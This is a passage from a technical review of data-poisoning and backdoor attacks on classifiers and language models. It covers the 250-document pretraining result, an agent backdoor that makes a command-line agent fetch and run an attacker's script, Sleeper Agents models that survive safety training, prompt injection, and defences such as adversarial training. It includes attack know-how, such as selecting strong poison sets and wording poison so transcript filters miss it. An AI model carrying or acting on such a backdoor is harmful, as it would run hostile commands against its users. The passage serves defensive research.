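where ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, δ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and V is the VC dimension, roughly the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples does not appear. A developer who collects ten times as much clean data reduces the poisoning rate tenfold, but the same poisoned examples are still enough.

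The formula doesn't give a practical estimate of how many poisoned examples are dangerous. A linear classifier of 784-pixel pictures has V = 785, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 7,900, which must still be multiplied by a constant the proof doesn't specify. Attackers in experiments need far fewer. The theorem also covers only two-class problems in which the poisoned examples are mislabeled and the learner fits its training data perfectly, a setting quite different from that of a language model.

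### One poisoned example

A single poisoned example is enough to backdoor some simple models. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed an attacker who knew all the training data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The attacker in this paper knows the type of model, the training method and settings, the number of training examples, the range of the model's outputs and a limit on how large a clean input can be.

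The proof uses a fact about spaces with many dimensions, which is that a random direction is almost at right angles to any given example. The attacker places the poisoned example at a distance r along such a direction. Let n be the number of clean examples, R the largest distance of any of them from the origin, τ a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the poison (the cosine of the angle), and C the weight that training gives to errors. A linear classifier trained in the usual way is a sum of the examples it has not comfortably fitted, each multiplied by C. If the poisoned example were among them, it would add Cr² to its own score, while the clean examples could take away at most CnτRr. The classifier counts an example as fitted once its score reaches 1. The attack therefore works if

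Cr² − CnτRr > 1, which means r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

The poisoned example must be larger when there is more clean data, since r grows with n. With 50,000 clean examples and τ = 0.05, it would have to be more than 2,500 times as large as the largest clean one. If the attacker knows a direction that clean data never use, like the special character in the spam filter, τ is effectively zero and r only has to exceed 1/√C. Then the poisoned and clean linear models give identical answers on all clean inputs.

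In practice, much smaller examples were enough. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and small neural networks on seven datasets, including spam, phishing websites and handwritten digits. In the classification tests, one poisoned example made the model give the attacker's answer on every triggered test input, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, which they divided into animals and vehicles, the poisoned example was no larger than the largest clean picture, but the trigger was about four times that size.

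The proof for neural networks covers only very wide ReLU networks (whose layers replace negative values with zero) without the constant terms that many networks add at each layer. Training must also leave the weights close to their random starting values. Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so an attacker can set off the backdoor by making the trigger larger. A developer who rejects or rescales oversized inputs would presumably stop many of these attacks. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether a filter would detect the poison or test language models, so their result is not evidence that one web page can plant a backdoor in a chatbot.

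### 250 documents in a pretraining set

For language models, the main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers examined whether an attacker has to control a fixed share of the training text or a fixed number of documents.

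The difference is large because bigger models usually train on more text. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens for every weight in the model. A model with 13 billion weights would train on 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of them, as an earlier study assumed, would have to write 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

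Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and trained with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

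The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure this effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and random tokens have very high perplexity. The researchers counted an average increase of 50 as noticeable damage to the text, and therefore as a successful attack.

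With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded at every model size and increased perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. Doubling or halving the amount of clean text made little difference. With 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor appeared in each run after the model had seen about the same number of them.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so the 250 documents contained

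250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

This was 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-parameter model, but only 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. If the attacker had needed the same share in both cases, the larger model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

Gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach, because the model only has to stop producing normal text and doesn't need to understand the request or carry out a task. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions. An attacker could use it to make a product fail on pages that contain the trigger, but not to steal a file.

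They therefore tried a second behaviour, switching from English to German after the trigger. To save money, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published intermediate checkpoints. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples.

The model also needed to see more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. In one test, Souly and colleagues fed batches of pure poison to checkpoints from about a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through Pythia's training. All three learned the backdoor well after four batches of 1,024 examples, or around 4,000 poisoned examples in total. The researchers tentatively suggest that the model must make a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing the poison together wastes most of it. An outsider whose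 documents end up scattered through a web dataset gets the more efficient arrangement without any effort.

The count refers to documents the model trains on. An outside attacker may have to publish many more, because developers filter their data and often use only part of what they collect. For example, if a developer kept one page in ten at random, the attacker would need to publish around 2,500 pages to get 250 into the dataset.

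### Fine-tuning and the choice of examples

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the datasets are much smaller. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

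The required number of poisoned examples was nearly, but not exactly, constant. In the formulas that Souly and colleagues fitted to the fine-tuning results, it grows roughly with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. By these formulas, a hundredfold increase in n adds only a handful of poisoned examples. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same points, so extrapolating far beyond the dataset sizes they tested would be unwise.

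The learning rate, which sets how much the weights change at each step, made more difference than the clean data. With 1,000 examples, the GPT-3.5 attack needed 90 poisoned ones at the lowest learning rate tested and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as large. Developers with the same data could therefore face quite different risks, so they have good reason to measure the resistance point of their own pipelines.

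In these experiments the researchers did not look for the strongest possible poisoned examples. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) kept the model, the clean data, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied only the choice of examples to poison. Across three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

To find the strongest sets of poisoned examples, the researchers ran many small trial fine-tunings and trained a second model to predict from a set's text how well it would work. They then added nine poisoned examples to 900 clean ones to create a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests. Random sets of nine had an average success rate of 20%, while the selected set reached 80%. On Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-weight model they could access only through a fine-tuning service, two selected examples among 200 clean ones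 had a 72% success rate, compared with an average of 16% for random pairs.

Poisoned examples that work well alone do not always work well together. In a smaller version of the refusal test, with four poisoned examples, Muhamed and colleagues got 0% from four copies of the best single example and 49% from the four that were individually best. A set they built by testing each addition reached 76%. The effective sets covered varied topics, which may have helped the model learn to respond to the trigger regardless of topic.

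Such a search requires the attacker to run hundreds or thousands of trial fine-tunings on a model similar to the target, and the result carries over only partly to other models. Muhamed and colleagues tested sets they had selected for LLaMA-3-8B on nine other models. For two of the backdoors, the selected sets did better than the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models, and for the third they did better on four. Still, a developer who tests a pipeline with random poison could conclude that it is safe at a poison level where a patient attacker would succeed. Likewise, Souly and colleagues' failure with 100 documents doesn't show that 100 are too few, because they did not try to find the best 100.

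Muhamed and colleagues also found a case where clean data mattered. When they doubled the clean data and kept their selected sets, the success rate fell to 0% if every update used the whole dataset, but reached 71% in some runs with ordinary small batches. When an attacker has only about the minimum number of poisoned examples needed, extra clean data and luck can determine whether the attack succeeds.

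### Fading under clean training

Most models go through more training after they have seen the poison, and this may remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued to train poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate of the German backdoor started close to 100% in all the models and fell slowly, at different speeds depending on how the researchers had arranged the poison. Because they had only three such cases, they did not draw a rule.

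Clean training can also help the attacker by making a tester who tries random phrases less likely to notice the backdoor. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes also switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training quickly corrected most of these mistakes, while the real trigger kept working for longer.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on all the poison first and then on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate dropped to nearly zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the success rate below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it almost to zero.

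This last test favoured the defender because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could choose examples that taught the exact opposite. A real developer would have to find the right behaviour by chance or by covering a great many behaviours. Souly and colleagues say they have not established how likely a backdoor is to survive realistic safety training.

Two studies from 2024 had already given mixed answers. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang, Javier Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 7 billion weights. According to Souly and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor survived both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Backdoors that made the model comply with harmful requests mostly did not survive. This is plausible,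 since safety training directly targets harmful compliance and seldom involves gibberish. All the models in that study trained on the same amount of text, so it could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data.

The other study, *Sleeper Agents* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have two kinds of backdoor, one of which inserted security flaws into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. *Sleeper Agents* is often the first study people cite on persistence, and it is good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place. Because the researchers had full control of the model and trained the backdoors in deliberately, the study provides little evidence about whether an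 outsider could plant one through web text.

### A backdoor that survived agent training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) combined these two parts. Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues assumed that an outsider can add text to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of the total, but knows nothing about the model, the later training or the software around the finished agent. They also assumed that the developer does everything else properly.

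The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent in three stages. They first trained it to imitate about 140,000 examples of command-line work, general answers and safe behaviour, then gave it preference training on safety, and finally trained it on command-line tasks with a reward for correct solutions. They repeated the process with three random seeds for each main combination of model size and attack.

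The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The command is fixed, but the attacker can replace the script at any time, so they don't have to decide during pretraining what the attack will do. Another model checked a sample of these commands and judged that well over 90% would have run as written.

They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was a type of file path that occurs naturally on a particular organisation's computers, so the victim's own request can set off the backdoor. None of the paths in the main test appeared in the poisoned documents. The backdoor worked about equally well in a separate test with paths that did appear there.

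The team ran the agent 32 times on each of roughly 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if any try contained the attacker's command. They argue that an attacker gets many chances in practice because an agent has many users and takes many steps. They also report the share of individual tries that succeeded, which is closer to what one user would face on one occasion. The table gives the averages after all clean training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

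| Weights | Natural trigger, any of 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string must have worked much better on a minority of prompts than on the rest. If it had a 1.8% chance of success on every try with every prompt, 32 tries would produce at least one success for about 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

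Part of the gap between the two triggers probably comes from the tasks. The prompts with the natural trigger asked the agent to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is normal. For the rare string, the team used unrelated tasks such as finding files, and removed requests to download or install anything, so running the attacker's command would depart much further from the user's request.

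Both success rates rose with model size. Hu and colleagues take this as a warning about frontier models, which are far larger than 4 billion weights. But individual models varied widely around the averages. With the natural trigger, the three 1.7-billion-weight models scored between 24.4% and 83.5%, and one of the smallest models scored higher than the lowest of them. All sizes also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the smallest model had 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. The trend may well continue, but three sizes are limited evidence for it.

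The backdoor survived clean training and became easier to detect. Immediately after pretraining, the 4-billion-weight models ran the command on an average of 30.2% of prompts with the natural trigger, and one model did so on only 1.3%. The average rose to 92.0% after the first stage of agent training and was still 92.7% at the end. A freshly pretrained model has not yet learned to act as an agent, so testing it reveals little about how it would behave as one. A developer who tests only the pretrained checkpoint could easily miss the backdoor.

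The controls show that the poison caused the behaviour. Models that went through the same process without poison never issued the attacker's command, with or without a trigger. Poisoned agents never issued it on a standard set of 300 clean command-line requests. When the team replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier and kept the rest of the prompt the same, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of tries. They describe no equivalent test for the natural trigger (the same setup requests with unrelated paths), so it is less certain how precisely that backdoor responds to its trigger.

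The poisoning was not detectable from ordinary performance either. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After agent training, they were about as good as the clean model at choosing the right command.

The wording of the poison made a large difference, as *Pick Your Poison* suggests. Documents that stated the association in ordinary prose worked much better than documents that imitated conversations with an agent. For the natural trigger, the prose reached 92.7% and the imitation conversations only 3.2%. Searching pretraining data for text that looks like an agent's transcript is therefore likely to miss the more effective poison.

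The attack became much weaker at lower poisoning rates. The team tested this on the 4-billion-weight model with the rare string and one seed. The success rate within 32 tries was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. At the lowest poisoning rate, the success rate in single tries was 0.07%. The right comparison for these figures is the 10.5% average for the rare string, not the 92.7%.

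### Whether the number is really constant

The two pretraining studies seem to disagree about how much poison an attacker needs.

| | Gibberish backdoor | Command backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion weights | 4 billion weights |
| Training text | 260 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
| Poisoned tokens | 0.42 million | 100 million |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | About 500,000 |
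| Poisoning rate | 0.00016% | 0.1% |
| Clean training afterwards | None | Three stages |

The command backdoor used about 240 times as many poisoned tokens on a smaller model, but its task was also harder. The agent had to reproduce an exact command in a setting that never appeared in the poisoned text, and the association had to survive three stages of training on other data.

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents on models of all three sizes, and the finished agents never ran the command. These documents were much shorter than those of Souly and colleagues, at about 200 tokens each, so the 250 contained about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the poison in the gibberish experiment. The result therefore does not contradict Souly and colleagues. The run with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison because it contained about 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the gibberish experiment.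 Its agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each.

Souly and colleagues found that, for a given simple behaviour and training method, the required number of poisoned examples hardly changes as the clean data grows. The number can be much higher for a harder behaviour, or for one that must survive more training, so 250 is not a general threshold. Souly and colleagues list both cases as open questions.

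It is also unclear whether the higher number stays constant. In three of the additional runs with the rare string, Hu and colleagues used the same 50,000 documents' worth of poison with different models and amounts of clean text. The final success rates within 32 tries were 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. If only the number of documents mattered, these rates should have been closer together. The middle model's rate was also higher than that of its three counterparts with ten times as much poison in 100 billion tokens, which averaged 4.0%. The differences may be mostly luck, since each additional run used a single seed, or the share of clean data may matter more for this behaviour than it did for gibberish.

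Whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of tokens would considerably change the risk for the largest models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would need 10 billion poisoned tokens. That is a lot to write and publish, but a well-funded attacker who can edit popular sources might manage it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone exploiting the timing of Wikipedia's copies could have controlled about 0.27% of one large pretraining dataset. If a constant 100 million tokens were enough, the share would be only 0.001%, and many more people could manage it.

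The attacker may need less poison than the 0.1% that worked. For the natural trigger on the 4-billion-weight model, Hu and colleagues tested 250 documents, which failed, and about 500,000, which succeeded on most prompts. They tested nothing in between, so the attack could start to work anywhere between those two amounts, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

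## Checking whether poisoning gives the attacker more than changing inputs does

Even if an outsider gets enough poison into a training set and the backdoor survives later training, the effort may have been wasted, because clean models also make mistakes on inputs designed to mislead them. If an attacker can get the same wrong answer from a clean model by changing only its input, the poison has added nothing, and removing it will not make the model safe.

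### What each attack requires

Take the image classifier again, and suppose an attacker wants it to answer "dog" whenever a small patch covers part of the picture. Let m be a mask that is 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere, and let δ be the patch's pixels. The altered picture is (1 − m)·x + m·δ. An evasion attacker takes the finished weights Θ as they are and searches for the patch that gives the lowest loss for the label "dog", added up over many pictures:

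δ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F((1 − m)·xᵢ + m·δ; Θ), "dog")

Researchers call the result an adversarial patch. It usually looks like a strange, colourful blotch, because its appearance depends on the model's weaknesses and the attacker has little control over it. A backdoor attacker instead chooses δ in advance and relies on the developer's own training program to find weights Θ that respond to δ.

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, describe both attacks with one formula, which lets the attacker change the input by at most ε and the model by at most δ (here a number, not a patch). Setting δ = 0 gives evasion, and setting ε = 0 gives poisoning aimed at unaltered inputs. A backdoor combines the two changes. A changed input may look wrong to a person, and a changed model may answer other inputs wrongly, so an attacker who can change both can keep each change small. Pang and colleagues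 found that the two kinds of change strengthen each other considerably. However, their attacker changes the model directly. An outsider facing a trusted pipeline has much less control over the balance between changing the input and changing the model.

The table compares the two attacks from the developer's side.

| | Evasion attack | Poison-based backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker must touch, and when | The input, once the model is in use | Some training data, perhaps months earlier, and then usually the input too |
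| What the attacker must know | The weights, the model's answers, or a similar model to practise on | How to get data into the training set; details of the model help but are often unnecessary |
| Who else can exploit the weakness | Anyone who repeats the search or copies the patch | Mainly people who know the trigger, though others may find it or a substitute |
| How large the input change must be | Typically 2–10% of the picture for a patch that works on most pictures | As little as one pixel |
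| How long the weakness lasts | Until the developer changes the model or blocks such inputs; it may reappear in other models trained on the same data | As long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it; it may return if the developer retrains on the same poison |
| Usual remedy | Filtering inputs, or training the model to resist them | Removing the poison and retraining; filtering works once somebody knows the trigger |

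### The argument that large triggers are pointless

In *Mithridates*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that many published backdoors would be useless to a sensible attacker. Using a backdoor normally requires poisoning the training data and later putting the trigger into an input, whereas evasion requires only changing an input. An attacker who can use the backdoor could therefore carry out an evasion attack instead and avoid the effort and risk of poisoning.

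Poisoning is then worthwhile only if it makes the second step easier, chiefly by allowing a smaller change to the input. Adversarial patches that reliably mislead a clean model cover about 2% to 10% of the picture. That is a square about 32 to 71 pixels wide on the 224-by-224-pixel pictures that many ImageNet classifiers use, and about 5 to 10 pixels wide on CIFAR-10's much smaller pictures. A backdoor with a trigger of this size does what a patch could have done without poisoning, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call it "pointless". They expect more backdoors to become pointless as research on patches improves.

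When an attack needs very little poison, a developer should still check whether it gives the attacker more than changing inputs would. On CIFAR-10, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed only three poisoned pictures out of 50,000 for a trigger covering 5% of the picture to reach about half of its full effect. They needed about 97 for a single-pixel trigger, which no adversarial patch could replace. An attacker has less reason to use the larger trigger, because an adversarial patch might do the same job without poisoning. The larger trigger is still a good worst case for the audits that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose.

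The attacker has to find a patch that works, which is harder if the company keeps its weights secret. But some patches also work on models the attacker has never had access to, and the evidence from clean models suggests that secrecy offers only limited protection.

### Working triggers in clean models

Some ordinary objects, called natural backdoors, behave like triggers although nobody planted them. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. They also cite an earlier finding that antlers make CIFAR-10 models more likely to label an image "deer". The tennis ball is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because the altered picture does contain a tennis ball and the label is partly right, whereas a model that labels a horse "dog" because of a red square is simply wrong.

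Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, give a less obvious case. A patch 25 pixels square, resembling a junco's eyes and beak, made a clean ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird. In the second round of TrojAI, a competition to tell backdoored models from clean ones, they found that up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. Some of these models classified synthetic traffic signs that differed only in a small symbol at the centre, so a patch resembling one sign's symbol was enough to change the answer.

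Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) did the most thorough search, in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They searched 56 normally trained models from the internet for natural versions of 20 published backdoor attacks. They accepted a trigger only if it changed the input no more than the planted original did, and they found 315, with at least one in every model. One patch made an ImageNet model give the chosen label on 93.82% of the 50,000 validation pictures. It covered 0.9% of the picture, less than the 2% at which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov start to call triggers pointless. Text models had the same weakness, and adding one ordinary word reversed a sentiment classifier's verdict on 90% of test reviews.

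Tao and colleagues built these triggers using the model itself and usually a few hundred pictures or fewer. To test whether an attacker could do without the model, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures but the same training data. Most triggers still succeeded more than 70% of the time, although one type succeeded only about half the time on some models. They conclude that the weakness comes mainly from the dataset. A company that trains on public pictures therefore gets limited protection from keeping its weights secret, since an attacker can train a substitute model on the same pictures.

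These results support the argument for patches, but Tao and colleagues tried five or six randomly chosen target labels per model and reported the highest success rate. An attacker who needs one particular label, such as a specific employee's name at a locked door, might do worse. An attacker who plants a backdoor picks the label in advance.

### Where poisoning gives the attacker more

Many triggers in the research are smaller than any known adversarial patch. At the extreme, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel on handwritten digits. A common choice on CIFAR-10 is a three-by-three-pixel square, which covers 0.9% of the image. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that small triggers may be an advantage of backdoors.

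Size is also a poor measure of how suspicious a trigger looks. The sunglasses that Chen and colleagues used as a trigger cover a good part of the face, but a guard wouldn't find them suspicious, though he might well stop a visitor with a printed blotch on his forehead. A poisoner can choose an ordinary object as the trigger, while an evasion attacker has to use whatever the search finds.

Some backdoors also have no natural counterpart. WaNet, one of the attacks Tao and colleagues studied, warps the whole image so slightly that it looks almost identical to the original. On 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, the best such warps they could find succeeded 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 88.3% for patches. They explain that these warps don't occur in the real world, so a clean model hasn't learned to respond to them.

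Poisoning can even make evasion easier for people who don't know about the backdoor. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) studied universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead a model on many different pictures. A smaller perturbation was enough to mislead backdoored models than clean ones, because the search for a perturbation tended to find the shortcut the model had learned for the trigger.

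A backdoor attacker usually, but not always, has to change the input as well as poison the training data. In the agent experiment with natural triggers, the victim's own request set off the backdoor. Evasion can't work this way, because somebody has to supply the misleading input.

A poisoned model can also output information that was not in a clean model's training data. An evasion attacker may be able to make a classifier give any answer on its fixed list, but the poisoned agent in that experiment produced the address of the attacker's server from memory. A clean agent was never trained on that address, so an evasion attacker would have to write it into the input, where a filter or an attentive user might notice it. The clean control models of Hu and colleagues never ran the attacker's command, but this does not rule out an input that would make a clean agent run a hostile one.

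### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An attacker who changes an agent's inputs would typically use a prompt injection, which is the natural alternative to a backdoor triggered by a rare string. Hu and colleagues delivered their trigger string in the same way as an injection, inside a ticket excerpt, chat message or piece of a log attached to a harmless task. Someone who can write that string into a log can also write an instruction there, such as "run this command".

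The backdoor is worth planting only if it works better than prompt injection. In the largest model, it succeeded in 1.8% of single tries, so an injection that worked once in fifty attempts would have been about as effective without any poisoning. But the rare string that triggers the backdoor contains no instruction or address for an injection filter to recognise, which could make a weak backdoor more attractive as developers get better at blocking injections.

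The natural trigger worked about half the time in the same model. Even an injection that worked more often might not be better for the attacker because, unlike the natural trigger, it needs a way into the victim's files or web pages.

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. A user who just wants a forbidden answer benefits from a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, like the one Souly and colleagues planted, only if jailbreaks fail, take many attempts or attract attention. A backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests or write gibberish serves a different purpose, so whether users can jailbreak the model has little bearing on whether that backdoor is worth planting.

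Success rates for jailbreaks and prompt injections depend heavily on the model, its filters, the task and the number of attempts, so a rate measured on one product is a poor baseline for another. Developers can get a usable baseline by running current attacks on their own system, with the same tasks and number of attempts as in the backdoor test. Comparing a backdoor's success rate within 32 attempts to a jailbreak's success rate on the first attempt would be misleading.

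### Comparing with a model trained without the suspect data

A developer who finds an input feature that seems to act as a trigger can check whether poison is responsible by testing the same feature on a comparable model trained without the suspect data. They cannot determine this from the attack success rate on their own model alone.

Khaddaj and colleagues provide a formal basis for this test. They write g(k) for the model's average output on examples with the trigger when k training examples contain it. If the attacker added p poisoned examples, the effect of the poison is

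g(p) − g(0).

An attack success rate alone estimates only the first term. The following figures are invented to show the calculation. They give the share of non-dog pictures that each model labels "dog".

| | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all the data | 1% | 95% |
| Comparable model trained without the suspect data | 1% | 40% |

The poison accounts for 95 − 40 = 55 percentage points. Of the other 40 points, 1 comes from ordinary mistakes and the rest come from a weakness that the clean model also has. Perhaps the patch looks like a dog's nose, or covers part of the animal that the model uses to classify it. Removing the poison and retraining would still leave the attacker with a patch that works 40% of the time.

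If the developer tests each model on 1,000 pictures, the random choice of pictures adds an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way. Differences between training runs can matter much more, as they did for Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents. The developer should therefore train several models of each kind, if the budget allows, and compare the averages.

The 55 points measure how much the poison contributed to this trigger, but not how much the attacker gained by poisoning. Without poison, the attacker would have searched for the best patch of the same size instead of using this one. If that patch succeeded 90% of the time on the clean model, poisoning gained the attacker only 5 points. Published figures allow a rough version of this comparison. In one study, WaNet succeeded 95.0% of the time on a poisoned CIFAR-10 model, while the best warps that Tao and colleagues found on clean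 models averaged 31.5%, a gain of more than 60 points from poisoning. For a small patch, the corresponding figures are 100% and 88.3%, a gain of about 12 points. The studies did not match their models or trigger sizes, but the difference between the two gains is large enough to be informative.

The test's reliability depends on how comparable the two models are. The second model should have the same architecture, settings and amount of data as the first, with trusted examples in place of the suspect ones. If both models start from the same tampered checkpoint, both will have the backdoor, so the difference between them will be close to zero and the developer will wrongly conclude that the weakness is natural. The same can happen if the developer uses a public model as the clean one, since its makers may have scraped the same poisoned pages. The developer can also mistake a natural difference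 for a backdoor. If the suspect supplier provided nearly all the pictures of people in hats, a model trained without them may respond to hats differently even if none of the pictures were poisoned.

Training a second large language model from scratch is often too expensive. A developer could compare smaller models instead, but a small difference there would not be very reassuring, because the agent backdoors worked better in larger models.

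Liu and colleagues developed an alternative method for image classifiers that needs no second model. Suppose a patch turns class A into class B. Their program looks for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping values between pictures of A and B also swaps the labels. It does the same for pictures of A with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch consists of features that normally distinguish the classes, and the program treats the backdoor as natural. This removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms that an existing scanner raised on clean models, but it also dismissed up to 30% of the real backdoors. A developer who worries more about poisoning than about false alarms might not accept that trade-off.

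### Whether training against evasion also protects against poison

The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training. At each step, the program first looks for a small change to every training picture that makes the model's error as large as possible. It then adjusts the weights to get the altered pictures right. In symbols, the developer minimises

Σᵢ max L(F(xᵢ′; Θ), yᵢ)

where the maximum is over all pictures xᵢ′ within a permitted distance of xᵢ. A model that keeps its answer when the input changes might be expected to ignore a trigger too.

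Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found the opposite in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*. They put a small patch on correctly labelled pictures of the target class, then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same poisoned data.

| Dataset | Backdoor success, normal training | Backdoor success, adversarial training | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
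|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 17.2% | 67.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% | 90.0% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% | 72.4% | 55.5% |

The effect was even larger with less poisoned data. At a poisoning rate of 1%, adversarial training raised the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.2% to 88.9%. A training method with a mathematical guarantee against small input changes also strengthened the backdoor.

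Weng and colleagues attribute this to the features the model learns. Adversarial training makes faint pixel patterns unreliable, so the model relies on features that survive small changes. A solid patch is such a feature, and it always comes with the same label. This is probably only part of the explanation, because a subtler trigger that just removed the blue from a small region also became more effective, rising from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10. In its published meta-review of the paper, NeurIPS (2020) favours the claim that robust models tend to pick up triggers that agree with the label, which is narrower than claiming a general trade-off.

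Adversarial training can work very well against poison with wrong labels. In an experiment by Manoj and Blum, a backdoor that always succeeded after normal training succeeded at most 5% of the time after adversarial training. The labels probably explain much of the disagreement. A horse with a tiny mark, labelled "dog", is very close to the same horse unmarked and labelled "horse", and a model that must treat nearby pictures alike cannot fit both. Correctly labelled poison, such as a marked dog labelled "dog", creates no such conflict. Manoj and Blum also saw the conflict during training, where the adversarially trained model's error on altered training pictures was 9% without poison and 13% with the lowest amount they tried.

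Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, call the finding of Weng and colleagues incomplete because the result also depends on which changes the training permits and how large they may be. When they let the program change each pixel's brightness slightly, a clean-label patch became more effective. Larger permitted changes reduced the patch's success rate to nearly zero, but also reduced the model's accuracy to about 70%. Letting the program move pixels around was a better defence. This distorts a patch easily, and it cut the success rate from 100% to 3% while accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Random movements that reduced accuracy by about as much left the attack with a 45% success rate.

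Moving pixels did little against an attack that blends a faint image into the whole picture, but small brightness changes cut that attack's success rate from 98% to 5%. Since a developer doesn't know which trigger to expect, Gao and colleagues combined the two methods. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average success rate dropped from 97% to 2%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 94% to 82%. That is about three times as many mistakes, which is a lot to accept for protection against an attack that may never happen.

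Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, argues that some price is unavoidable. He adds a penalty for sensitivity to the input, so that the developer minimises

E[L] + (κ/2)·E‖∇ₓL‖²

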